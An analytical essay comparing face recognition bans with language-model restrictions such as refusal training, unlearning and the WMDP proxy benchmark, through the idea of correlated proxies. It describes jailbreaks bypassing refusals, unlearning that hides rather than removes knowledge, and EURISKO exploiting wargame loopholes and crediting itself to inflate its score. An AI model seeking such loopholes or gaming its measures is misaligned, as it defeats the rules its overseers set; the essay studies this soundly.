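# Technique-based prohibitions and the return of banned capabilities through correlated proxies

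## Banning a method, banning a function and banning an outcome

A technique-based prohibition forbids a named method, input or item. San Francisco adopted one in 2019, when it barred city departments from obtaining or using face recognition. The City and County of San Francisco (2019) defined the forbidden technology as an automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying a person "based on an individual's face". Software that follows a person from one video to the next by build, hair, coat and backpack falls outside this definition because it does not use the face. City departments ordinarily need an approved policy for such software, as they do for any surveillance tool, but the city does not ban it.

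Companies already sell such software, including Veritone's Track. In MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), Nathan Wessler, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a person who wears the same boots, coat and backpack every day in winter. Wessler considers following that person across many saved videos "pretty equivalent to face recognition". When the article appeared, it was unclear whether any police force was doing this in a place that bans face recognition.

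The coat and the backpack are proxies. A proxy is a permitted signal or skill that correlates with the banned one and can partly replace it. Substitution means switching from a banned method to a permitted one that serves the same purpose. How much a ban takes away depends on the banned signal's residual information, which is what the signal would add for someone who already knew all the permitted proxies. Information theory defines this quantity exactly. If a camera covers a station entrance on a January morning, and build, coat, boots and bag already single out one commuter among the few hundred who pass, the face adds almost nothing when trying to find that commuter an hour later at another station. The face adds a great deal in a crowd of schoolchildren in uniform. It also adds a great deal over longer periods, because the commuter will have the same face in July but will probably have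 put the coat away.

### Three ways to write the rule

A legislature that objects to face recognition can ban the method itself. It can also write a function-based prohibition, which forbids doing a stated job by any means, or an outcome-based prohibition, which forbids a result however it comes about. A company that does not want its language model to help people build weapons has much the same choice.

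| Kind of prohibition | What it forbids | In surveillance | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique-based | A named method, input or item | No face recognition | Erase these facts, or decline these requests |
| Function-based | A stated job, by any means | No identification at a distance by any bodily trait | Be unable to do this by any route |
| Outcome-based | A result in the world | No warrantless tracking | No user obtains harmful help |

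Which surveillance tools each rule catches depends on how face recognition, gait recognition and person re-identification differ. Face recognition identifies a person from the face, typically by searching a database of known people. Gait recognition identifies a person from the way they walk, usually from a short video clip. Person re-identification recognises the same person in different footage from whole-body appearance, often clothing. According to *OptiGait-LGBM* (2025), ordinary recognition retrieves a known identity from a database, whereas re-identification matches people without prior knowledge of who they are. The categories overlap because re-identification is a task, and face and gait are signals that can be used for it. *OptiGait-LGBM*, for example, uses gait to re-identify people. Re-identification does not always depend on people wearing the same clothes. *Probing Identity-Specific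 Motion Signatures* (2026) lists several datasets that researchers built specifically to study people who change their clothes between sightings.

A ban on face recognition covers none of this except the face. A ban on identification at a distance by any bodily trait would also cover gait and probably build. But even this broader rule does not clearly cover Wessler's winter commuter, because a backpack is not a bodily trait. Wessler also notes that many of these laws use the phrase "biometric data" without clearly defining it. The phrase generally refers to characteristics that do not change, such as faces, gait and fingerprints, and body size is a borderline case. The word "identification" leaves a second gap, because a vendor could argue that software which only links one sighting to another identifies nobody. The person on the video could still be named, though, because a single sighting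 in which they show an identity card puts a name to the whole trail.

Only a rule against warrantless tracking applies whether police follow a person by coat, gait or face. The closest equivalent in American law comes from the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about the location records that phone companies hold, the Supreme Court reasoned that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements". The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding that a police request for cellphone users' location data is a search and generally requires a warrant, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*. *Chatrie* concerned a few hours of such data, according to the UNC School of Government's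 *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), while *Carpenter* concerned days or months. The reasoning in *Carpenter* depends largely on what the police learn about a person, so it resembles an outcome-based rule. However, both cases concerned phone records, and neither settles whether police need a warrant to track someone by their coat through camera footage.

Writers on regulation describe a similar choice between design standards and performance standards. A design standard prescribes exactly how to comply. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) defines a performance standard as one that specifies the required outcome and leaves the means to whoever must comply. Coglianese also classifies rules by whether they mandate means or ends, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem (narrow) or the problem itself (broad). In this classification,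 a technique ban is a narrow rule about means, a function ban is a narrow rule about ends, and an outcome ban is a broad rule about ends, close to a general duty or a liability rule.

The broader rule is not always better. Coglianese and Nash point out that performance standards depend on a regulator's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance, and sometimes nobody can get the information. An auditor can check whether a police department has face recognition software much more easily than whether any officer anywhere has tracked someone without a warrant. In 2023, the White House budget office drafted advice that performance standards "are often superior" to design standards. The Regulatory Review's *OMB Should Promote Evidence-Based Regulatory Design* (2023) criticised the advice as overbroad and perhaps more ideological than empirical.

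### The same rules for a language model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines pretraining as the initial and most compute-intensive stage, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Pretraining uses so much data that nobody chooses each fact the model learns, and the model may learn things its developer would rather it did not know.

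One response is to filter unwanted material out of the data before pretraining. Another is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Users sometimes bypass refusals with specially designed prompts called jailbreaks. The third option is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills. Researchers typically work with a forget set, the material the method should remove, and a retain set, the material it should leave intact. A common approach raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.

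Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish removing information from making it harder to reach, and offer a test. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer in that world trained the same model and applied the same unlearning method to the date. If the method removes the date, the finished weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds. A predictable difference would mean that the weights still carry a trace of the date, whatever the model replies when asked.

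All of these measures are technique-based because the developer names some material or some requests and acts on those. A function-based ban requires that the model be unable to do something by any route, which is much harder to achieve. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers can remove discrete pieces of data from a training set, but a capability may arise from patterns spread across everything that remains. For example, formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from a high-school chemistry curriculum, but removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would remove far too much.

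Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can produce recognisable pictures of Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted ones, because the data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. A user can also supply missing information in the prompt. The researchers therefore warn policymakers not to expect unlearning to produce a model that does "everything but X".

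An outcome-based rule requires that no user obtain harmful help, which depends on more than the model. Bogen and colleagues ask what happens if a user already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and wants only an explanation of a step they do not follow, or lacks one detail that is innocuous on its own. The answer would be dangerous because of what else this user knows, not because of anything in the answer itself. No change to the weights can account for that knowledge in advance, so the rule has to bind people as well, for instance through licences and acceptable-use policies, which brings the monitoring problems that Coglianese and Nash describe.

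Even measuring whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge requires a proxy, because a public exam on how to build weapons would help people build them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is "a precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous material in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The paper's version has 4,157 questions with four choices each; later papers use a set of 3,668. In the police case, correlation between the coat and the person lets a banned capability back in, whereas here the developer hopes correlation will extend the erasure, so that a model which loses the neighbouring knowledge also loses the dangerous knowledge.

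Li and colleagues add that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. They argue that a model with a low score, however, probably lacks the knowledge it would need. That inference looks sound for a model that never learned the material, but it is less certain after unlearning, because a model could also score low if the knowledge were hidden rather than removed.

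### Restraining a person and altering a model

An important difference between surveillance law and unlearning in language models is that people may look for substitutes after a law restrains them, while a model may already have the substitute stored when unlearning alters it.

A face recognition ban fails only if somebody in the police department wants a replacement, finds a vendor, gets the money and accepts the risk that a court or the city council will object. The department's video already shows coats and gaits as well as faces, but a person still has to decide to extract that information. Any of these steps can fall through, so a ban may hold for years because nobody bothers to use an excellent proxy. If officers do start switching to the proxy, a legislature that notices can amend the law.

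A banned capability can return in a model without any such motive. Pretraining teaches a model related material along with the forbidden material. Bogen and colleagues stress that deleting information from a model is not like deleting data from a database, because nobody can cleanly locate a single fact among the weights. Deeb and Roger concluded that the unlearning methods they tested had mostly hidden the targeted information. Someone still has to write the jailbreak or run the fine-tuning, but instead of building a replacement capability, that person may only need to find a way to reach one that pretraining has already produced.

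Some methods of restricting a model resemble laws more than others do. Refusal training is fairly close to a law because it changes the model's conduct but leaves its ability unchanged. Data filtering is more like preventing an item from being made than forbidding its use. In every case, what the rule forbids is correlated with something it permits. People substitute one for the other because they respond to incentives and search for alternatives, whereas substitution in a model arises from how it stores information and generalises. Evidence that employers found a way round a rule is therefore not evidence about how a neural network stores facts, or vice versa.

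The texts of face recognition bans and reporting on what police buy can show what remains lawful and whether anyone sells it, but seldom how often officers use it. Laboratory tests of identification without faces measure how well a proxy works on a particular dataset, but identification may be easier or harder with the cameras and crowds of a real city. The best evidence of what people do after a ban comes from natural experiments, in which a new rule covers some places or firms but not other, comparable ones. Economists have had several of these to study, created by bans on the use of criminal records, credit histories and gender. These studies observe people acting under real incentives, but researchers often have to infer the proxy from the results because nobody recorded how each decision was made.

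Researchers who study language models can experiment on them directly, by retraining an unlearned model on related facts to see what comes back, or by training a model that never saw the banned material and testing what it can still do. These experiments show a good deal about the model tested, but much less about whether a real attacker would make the effort. Case histories of fields that have tried both kinds of rule cover the longest periods, often decades, but have no control group.

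## Theory: why blocking one route leaves a similar one open

Theories from AI alignment and algorithmic fairness both predict that banning one method will leave a similar one open. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, start from an agent that searches for the best option it can find. Fairness researchers start from correlated data, and their argument holds even when nobody is trying to get around the rule.

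### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose an agent ranks its options by a criterion U, and option X scores highest. The designers dislike X, so they write a description that covers it and subtract a large penalty P from the score of anything that fits. U itself hasn't changed, and options that resemble X usually share whatever made it score well. The agent's new top choice is therefore likely to be the option most like X that escapes P. If the designers dislike that one too and penalise it, the same thing happens again. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, warns in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the replacement may be "just as dangerous" as the original.

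In a stock example, programmers build an AI system to make people happy, and it plans to give everyone heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, and the system switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug they can list, and the system sets out to invent one that is not on the list. They penalise using machines to administer drugs, and the system plans to pay people to do it. Each penalty covers the plan the programmers have just seen, but drugs still score well under U because they produce intense pleasure with few resources.

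When X is penalized, the agent moves to the best option left, which is not necessarily the one nearest to X. That option will often resemble X because similar options tend to have similar scores. Suppose the options are points on a map and U is the height of the ground. If there is a single hill and the penalty fences off its summit, the highest open ground is right next to the fence. If there is a second hill some distance away, the agent may go there instead, and the replacement may look nothing like X.

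The argument has three preconditions. First, the agent must choose by consequences, or run some search that could arrive at a substitute for the same reason it arrived at X. By contrast, a program that follows a fixed script stops working when somebody deletes a step. Second, the domain must contain so many options near X that nobody can be sure of having described them all. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. If they had one, they could make it the agent's criterion and would need no patches.

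Tic-tac-toe is too simple to meet the richness condition. Designers who penalise playing in the centre can check every position and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose while escaping their definition of "centre". Chess has far too many positions to check this way, but its rules define checkmate completely, so a program that plays for checkmate does not need an ever-longer list of forbidden moves. In policing, by contrast, nobody can list all the ways to follow a person through a city or write down exactly which kinds of following are acceptable.

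One objection is that the argument refutes a design no competent engineer would choose, because a system that maximises an explicit quantity minus a list of ad hoc penalties looks unworkable for many other reasons too. That may be true of AI systems, but the objection is weaker for law, because legislatures routinely leave people's incentives as they are and penalise particular acts.

### EURISKO and the wargame

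An often-cited example in this field is EURISKO, a computer program that designed fleets for a science-fiction wargame. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built it and entered its fleet in a Trillion Credit Squadron tournament in San Mateo, California, in July 1981. In this tournament version of the game Traveller, players spent an imaginary trillion credits on up to 100 ships and then fought each other. According to *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values apiece, far too many combinations to check one by one.

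EURISKO simulated battles, altered the fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Lenat gave it a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun, and most of the other finalists brought similar fleets. After 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and sank about five, which left 81 against 15, and most opponents soon resigned.

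The organisers then changed the rules. One of EURISKO's ships was so small and agile that normal enemy ships could not hit it. A losing fleet could leave that ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, and then restart the battle. The organisers banned repairs, which made the tactic nearly worthless. They also banned fighters that carried themselves into battle and then threw away the extra equipment.

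Another patch concerned fuel tenders, the ships that each fleet had to hold back from the fighting. EURISKO's fleet used warships as tenders, so a damaged ship at the front could change places with a fresh one. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had only used it in desperation. The organisers slowed the exchange. In a companion article, Lenat reports that the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One new loophole involved sinking one's own damaged ship so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. Like the exchange, this removed a damaged ship from the fighting.

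Human players also looked for loopholes. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, noted that many used robot pilots to get round a limit on pilots, and proposed to "make the no robots rule more specific".

Lenat won again in 1982, although the organisers had announced the final rules only about a week beforehand. After two rounds of trouble with particular designs, they effectively excluded Lenat himself. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), they told him that they would discontinue the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

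Some details of the popular story are wrong. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, lists three separate tournaments in 1981, with three winners and no play-off, rather than the contest for a national champion that Johnson describes. EURISKO also had help from Lenat, who went through its output after about every twelve hours of machine time and discarded bad rules. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

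The more serious problem is that the 1982 fleet does not look like the "nearest" substitute for the 1981 one. It was almost the reverse, with most of its ships very fast and completely unarmoured. At the level of whole fleets, this looks like a move to the second hill. More abstract ideas survived the rule changes, including a rule of thumb that the best design is nearly, but not quite, extreme. The self-sinking ship is a better example of a near substitute. EURISKO is therefore good evidence that patches to a complicated set of rules can open new loopholes, but weaker evidence that the next loophole will resemble the last.

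### Redundant encodings

Substitution can also happen without anyone looking for a loophole. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists "redundant encodings" among discriminatory practices. A redundant encoding is information about a protected attribute, such as race, that remains in the data after someone deletes the attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, can reveal gender, and so can a combination of features, such as a browsing history. Relying on deletion alone to prevent discrimination is called "fairness through unawareness", and it fails because the remaining features can still reveal the attribute.

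Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon leave. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work. Because American cities are segregated, that distance can also reveal a good deal about race. Evolv dropped this predictor, though other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst could not offer an obvious threshold for when a useful feature becomes too closely correlated with a protected group.

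They also observed that disparate impact law, which covers neutral practices that hurt one group more than others, handles such cases badly. A model that relies on proxies may be accurate, and employers can defend an accurate model as job-related. Their later article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), connects this to an old tension between two theories of discrimination law. Under anticlassification, the wrong is sorting people by a protected category, which leads naturally to a ban on using the category. Antisubordination is concerned with whether a decision keeps a group in a lower position, whatever data the decision-maker used.

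Machine learning makes substitution nearly automatic. A training algorithm gives weight to whatever inputs reduce its prediction error. If an engineer removes a useful input, training shifts the weight to others that carry the same information, and the engineer may not know which. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that withholding the most intuitive proxies "simply causes AIs to locate less intuitive proxies". Training is a search, so it meets the first precondition of the alignment argument even though nobody involved has a motive to discriminate. Facts can also be redundant. A language model may deduce an erased fact from related ones unless its developer blocks every way of deducing it.

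### How much a ban removes

Let Y be the target that someone wants to know, X the banned signal and Z the permitted proxies. The residual information is I(Y;X|Z), the conditional mutual information between the target and the banned signal given the proxies. In terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

I(Y;X|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows the proxies. The second is what remains for someone who knows the banned signal too. A standard identity shows why this is the right quantity:

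I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

Before the ban, a decision-maker could use all the information on the left-hand side. Afterwards, only I(Y;Z) is available, so the ban removes exactly the residual information.

How informative X is on its own doesn't determine how much information a ban on X removes. The commuter's face at the station was a strong signal, but it added almost nothing to the others. A signal that is useless alone can also be essential in combination. Suppose Y is whether two fair coin tosses match, X is one toss and Z is the other. Neither toss alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so a ban on looking at X removes a full bit of information about Y.

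A Gaussian example, in which every variable follows a bell curve, shows how quickly weak proxies add up. Let X have a variance of 1, and let each proxy equal X plus an independent error. For a proxy to have a correlation of 0.8 with X, its error must have a variance of 0.5625, because 1/√1.5625 = 0.8. Averaging k proxies leaves X intact and divides the error variance by k. The share of X's variance that the proxies recover is then

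1 / (1 + 0.5625/k) = k / (k + 0.5625)

This comes to 64% for one proxy, 84% for three and 90% for five.

Independent errors are a generous assumption. The commuter's coat and boots, for example, fail together when the weather turns warm. If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the error variance of the average is 0.5625 × (r + (1 − r)/k), and the recovered share falls:

| Number of proxies | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.2 | Error correlation 0.5 |
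|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 78% |

If the proxies' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, an unlimited number of proxies does no better than two with independent errors. Someone who wants to replace a banned signal therefore gains more from a different kind of proxy than from another of the same kind.

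These percentages measure how well the proxies recover X. Calculating how much information about Y the ban removes takes one more step. Suppose Y has a correlation of 0.5 with X, and the proxies carry information about Y only through X. With no proxies, banning X removes 0.21 bits of information about Y. With one proxy, the ban removes 0.08 bits. With five independent proxies, it removes 0.024 bits, about an eighth of what it removes with none.

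When the recovered share is 90%, the remaining error is still about a third of a standard deviation, and whether that matters depends on the use. The error would barely affect an insurer sorting customers into high and low risk, but a police force trying to pick one person out of a million would get a great many false matches.

The example also assumes that correlation captures all the information the proxies carry, which is true for Gaussian variables but often false for real data. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, agrees that blocking protected categories rarely works, and proposes altering the data before training. One such technique, correlation removal, adjusts each feature to remove its linear correlation with the protected attribute. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested it on models that make predictions from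 tables of data. After the adjustment, the models could predict the protected attribute with 100% accuracy. The researchers think the adjustment left a trace of the attribute in every feature. When they adjusted the training data but not the test data, that accuracy fell significantly and the predictions became fairer.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found a related problem in models trained on chest X-rays. It used probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict a patient's demographic group from a model's internal representation. In an exploratory test, nonlinear probes found demographic information that linear probes had missed. A probe that does no better than chance does not prove that the representation is independent of demographic group, because a stronger probe might succeed. An auditor with weak tools will therefore tend to underestimate how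 much information the proxies still carry after a ban. One method in the comparison did remove the demographic information, but only by giving the same output for every patient, which made the model useless.

### When a ban still bites

Residual information does not measure cost. Suppose a face search costs a police department $5, and a search by clothing costs $200 because officers have to check many false matches by hand. After a ban on face recognition, detectives will still pay for a clothing search in a murder case, but probably not to find a bicycle thief. The ban would therefore end most searches, even if clothing eventually led to the right person every time, so that the residual information was zero.

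Barocas and Selbst describe the same pressure in hiring. More detailed data could identify good candidates whom employers overlook, but employers may keep relying on the reputation of an applicant's college because that information is free. Barocas and Selbst also doubt that many prejudiced employers would bother to mine data for obscure proxies, since discrimination is already hard to prove and the extra disguise would gain them little. The effort of finding a proxy therefore deters deliberate substitution more than accidental substitution, because a training algorithm that is already running will pick up a proxy with no extra work.

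A ban also changes outcomes when the substitute is less accurate, though not always as its supporters hoped. If officers replace a good face match with a poor clothing match, they may successfully track fewer people and stop more of the wrong people.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

As a remedy, Armstrong proposes treating each patch as an example of a broader restriction. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner tells it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner adds another patch. After a few rounds, the robot should infer that it must not break vases at all. Armstrong points out that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room or light.

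The hope is that a system could also generalize from patches to cases that resemble them less. For example, given patches against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, it might work out that it must not imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether a system could do this, and did not resolve the worry that it would learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

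Commenters on the post disagreed about which rule a learner would adopt. One suggested that neural networks favour simple explanations, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest explanation is sometimes wrong. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "make them press the button" fits the evidence at least as well as whatever they were trying to teach. A third commenter thought the vase example was unfair to engineers, who would write a more general patch, just as a child scolded for breaking a white vase does not conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Armstrong later said that the post was old and that he didn't "really agree with" it any more.

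The idea is more promising than that remark suggests, because language model developers already rely on something like it. Refusal training depends on the model generalising from its examples to requests it has not seen. But the examples come from misuse that somebody noticed, so a substitute that works by an unfamiliar mechanism may lie outside any pattern they share. Nobody can check the learned boundary by reading it, the way a court can read a statute.

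### Allowing only approved strategies

A more cautious remedy is for designers to approve certain strategies and forbid all others, so that a new strategy is off limits until someone has examined it. A lender could likewise list the few inputs it permits instead of the ones it bans.

The Gaussian example gives a rough estimate of how much an approved list helps. A lender with hundreds of available columns may be able to reconstruct a banned attribute almost completely. If the list contains only two proxies, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the attribute and independent errors, the lender can recover at most 78% of the attribute's variance. That is still a large share, and income or debt may have to stay on the list because lenders have good reasons to use them.

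Choices that are each permitted can also combine in ways that nobody approved. The rules explicitly allowed EURISKO's exchange of damaged ships for fresh ones. Under another rule, each hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, both of which were legal. The first hit then cut the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

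An approved list that covered whole plans instead of single moves would catch such combinations, but someone would have to review every plan. The list would also exclude good ideas that nobody had thought of, and its maintainers would face constant requests for additions. Such a list suits a narrow task better than a general-purpose assistant, which is valuable largely because it can do things its developer did not foresee.

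### The gap between the measured and the intended outcome

An outcome-based rule doesn't need a list of banned methods, but it does need a way to measure the outcome. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Because the rule penalizes bad measured outcomes, the nearest unblocked strategy is whatever improves the measurement without improving the intended result, as when a carmaker tunes an engine for the emissions test.

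Dwork and colleagues showed how this can happen with statistical parity, which requires the people who receive a favourable decision to have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. A bank could offer loans to the same proportion of two groups while choosing the most reliable borrowers from one and the least reliable from the other. This would satisfy the rule but treat the second group's reliable borrowers unfairly, and the bank could later cite that group's defaults as a reason not to lend to it.

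Dwork and colleagues propose instead to treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y, the probabilities of the decisions they receive may differ by no more than a distance d(x,y), which expresses how different the two are for the task at hand. This rules out the bank's trick if someone can supply the right distance. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and expect that in practice the metric will be only society's best current approximation.

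Equalized odds, another measure of fairness, requires a model's predictions to be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) notes that these predictions may still carry information about the group, so a model can satisfy equalized odds but fail a stricter test.

Each of EURISKO's rules of thumb had a number rating its worth, and Johnson describes one new rule whose number kept rising. Lenat found that the rule did no useful work. It looked for the most highly valued concepts in the system and inserted its own name as their creator.

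Tests of unlearning can fail in the same way. In one kind of test, a data owner plants a hidden trigger in the data and later checks whether the model still responds to it. In another, the developer supplies a record of the unlearning process for others to reproduce. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can train a model that passes both kinds of test but still retains the information it was supposed to lose.

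## Face recognition bans: what the texts cover and what police did next

Whether police may track someone by their coat depends largely on how the law defines a few terms. The definitions vary considerably across seven laws: city ordinances in San Francisco and Oakland, state statutes in Maine, Montana and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act, and a French law on automated video analysis. Only Oakland's began as a face recognition ban and later expanded to cover other bodily traits.

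### Laws about faces

San Francisco's drafters knew about the alternatives to face recognition. The city's law lists gait-recognition software, licence plate readers and cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to locate phones, among its examples of surveillance technology, but it bans none of them. A department that wants one must normally write an impact report and a policy. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, may approve the policy only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs.

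Since voters passed Proposition E in March 2024, the San Francisco police department may start using a new surveillance technology and has a year to submit a policy for it. It may keep using the technology after that unless the Board of Supervisors disapproves. Police could therefore track people by clothing for up to a year before the supervisors saw a policy. The Board revised the face recognition ban in December 2019 but did not extend it to other traits. The current text lets departments own devices with built-in face recognition that nobody can delete, as long as nobody uses that feature.

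The Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021) also applies only to the face, but its definition is wider, covering any automated process that helps to identify a person from their face or captures information about them from it. Software that only links one unnamed face to another probably falls under the second part. Police may still request a face search to investigate a serious crime when they have probable cause, to identify someone who has died, or to find a missing person. They must usually send the request through the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles or the State Police. By January 2026, the legislature had not amended the statute.

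Montana's definitions depend on matching faces with a database or list. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), "facial identification" means comparing an unknown person's face with a database of images to identify them. "Continuous facial surveillance" means monitoring public places, or scanning stored footage, to match faces with a list prepared in advance. Montana Code Annotated's *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* (2025) bans this surveillance entirely, but police with a warrant may use face recognition in other ways to investigate serious crimes.

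Montana may have left a gap even for faces. If a program recognises the same unnamed face in two video clips without consulting a list, a vendor could argue that this meets neither definition, although a court might treat the stored footage as a database of images. The definitions, which legislators amended twice in 2025, still refer only to faces.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) requires private companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect a biometric identifier. The Act defines biometric identifiers as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, so gait is not covered. It also expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour, which are much of what a search by build and clothing uses. It does not bind police, or contractors while they work for a government agency. A 2024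 amendment limited the damages people can claim but did not change the list of identifiers.

### Laws about bodies

Oakland banned city use of face recognition in 2019 and widened the ban in January 2021. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) cites as reasons the US Department of Defense's announcement that it was testing a laser that identifies people by their heartbeat from up to 200 metres away, and tests of gait recognition by police in China. The council mentioned no such use in Oakland, so it seems to have acted before its own police had used either technique. EFF, a digital rights group, reported that the vote was unanimous and believed that Oakland was the first city to ban government use of voice recognition.

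The new ban covers any automated process that helps to identify a person, or generates information about them, from "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristics ascertained from a distance". These characteristics clearly include gait. The ban also covers logging them to infer where someone is. Software that links sightings of a person without identifying them is covered too, because a link between two sightings is information about that person.

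It is less clear how Oakland's ban applies to searches by clothing. A police search for a tall, heavy man in a red coat is probably illegal because build is a physiological characteristic, but a search for the red coat alone is probably legal, unless a court decides that wearing the same coat every day is a behavioural characteristic.

The EU's AI Act (2024) takes a similar approach but bans less. Article 5 bars police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding abduction victims, countering imminent terrorist threats, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. The Act defines biometric data in terms of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and a recital, which guides interpretation, mentions gait, posture and body shape alongside the face.

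But a system counts as remote biometric identification only if it compares people with a reference database, so a tool that follows an unnamed pedestrian from camera to camera may fall outside the ban. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates separately. Article 5 also contains a technique-based rule, which prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.

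France's law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics set up a trial of software that analyses camera feeds at large events. The software may not use face recognition or any other biometric data, and may not link its results automatically to other personal data. A decree lists eight kinds of event it may detect, including abandoned objects, fires, falls and dangerous crowding. This list restricts surveillance more than the biometric ban does. For example, the software may not search for a man in a red coat, because that is not one of the eight events, even though the search needs no biometric data. Of the seven laws, this one comes closest to allowing only approved strategies.

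The French experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament added an extension to a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the bill. Legislators then proposed it again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with an end date of 31 December 2027.

| Law | Face | Gait | Clothing plus body size | Vehicle or phone location | Kind of rule |
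|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban | Approval needed | Approval needed | Approval needed | Technique-based |
| Oakland | Ban | Ban | Probable ban if the search uses body size; doubtful for clothing alone | Approval needed | Function-based |
| Maine | Ban with exceptions | No rule | No rule | No rule | Technique-based |
| Montana | Ban with exceptions | No rule | No rule | No rule | Technique-based |
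| Illinois | Consent needed, private companies only | No rule | Express exclusion for physical descriptions | No rule | Technique-based |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on live police identification, with exceptions | Same as face | Unclear for body size; no ban for clothing | No ban | Mostly function-based |
| France, video experiment | Ban | Ban | Not on the approved list | No automatic links to other data | Technique ban plus approved list |

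The table covers only these seven texts, and other law may also apply, as *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* do to phone records. None of the seven is outcome-based. Even Oakland's ordinance would let police follow someone's car across the city if the council had approved the plate readers.

### Veritone Track

Track, the Veritone product that follows people without using their faces, has had the most attention. According to MIT Technology Review, users can search for people by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. Futurism describes submenus that divide accessories into backpack, briefcase, scarf and so on, and upper-body clothing by colour, sleeve and type. The user narrows down the possible matches that Track returns, and the software assembles a timeline of the person's movements across different cameras. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, YouTube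 or residents' doorbells. The algorithm uses skin tone, among other attributes, to tell people apart, but users cannot search by it.

In StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn't need biometrics or license plates* (2024), Veritone described Track as "in trials" with a number of customers. By May 2025, Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors had been using it in criminal investigations since August 2024. The public sector made up only 6% of Veritone's business but was its fastest-growing market.

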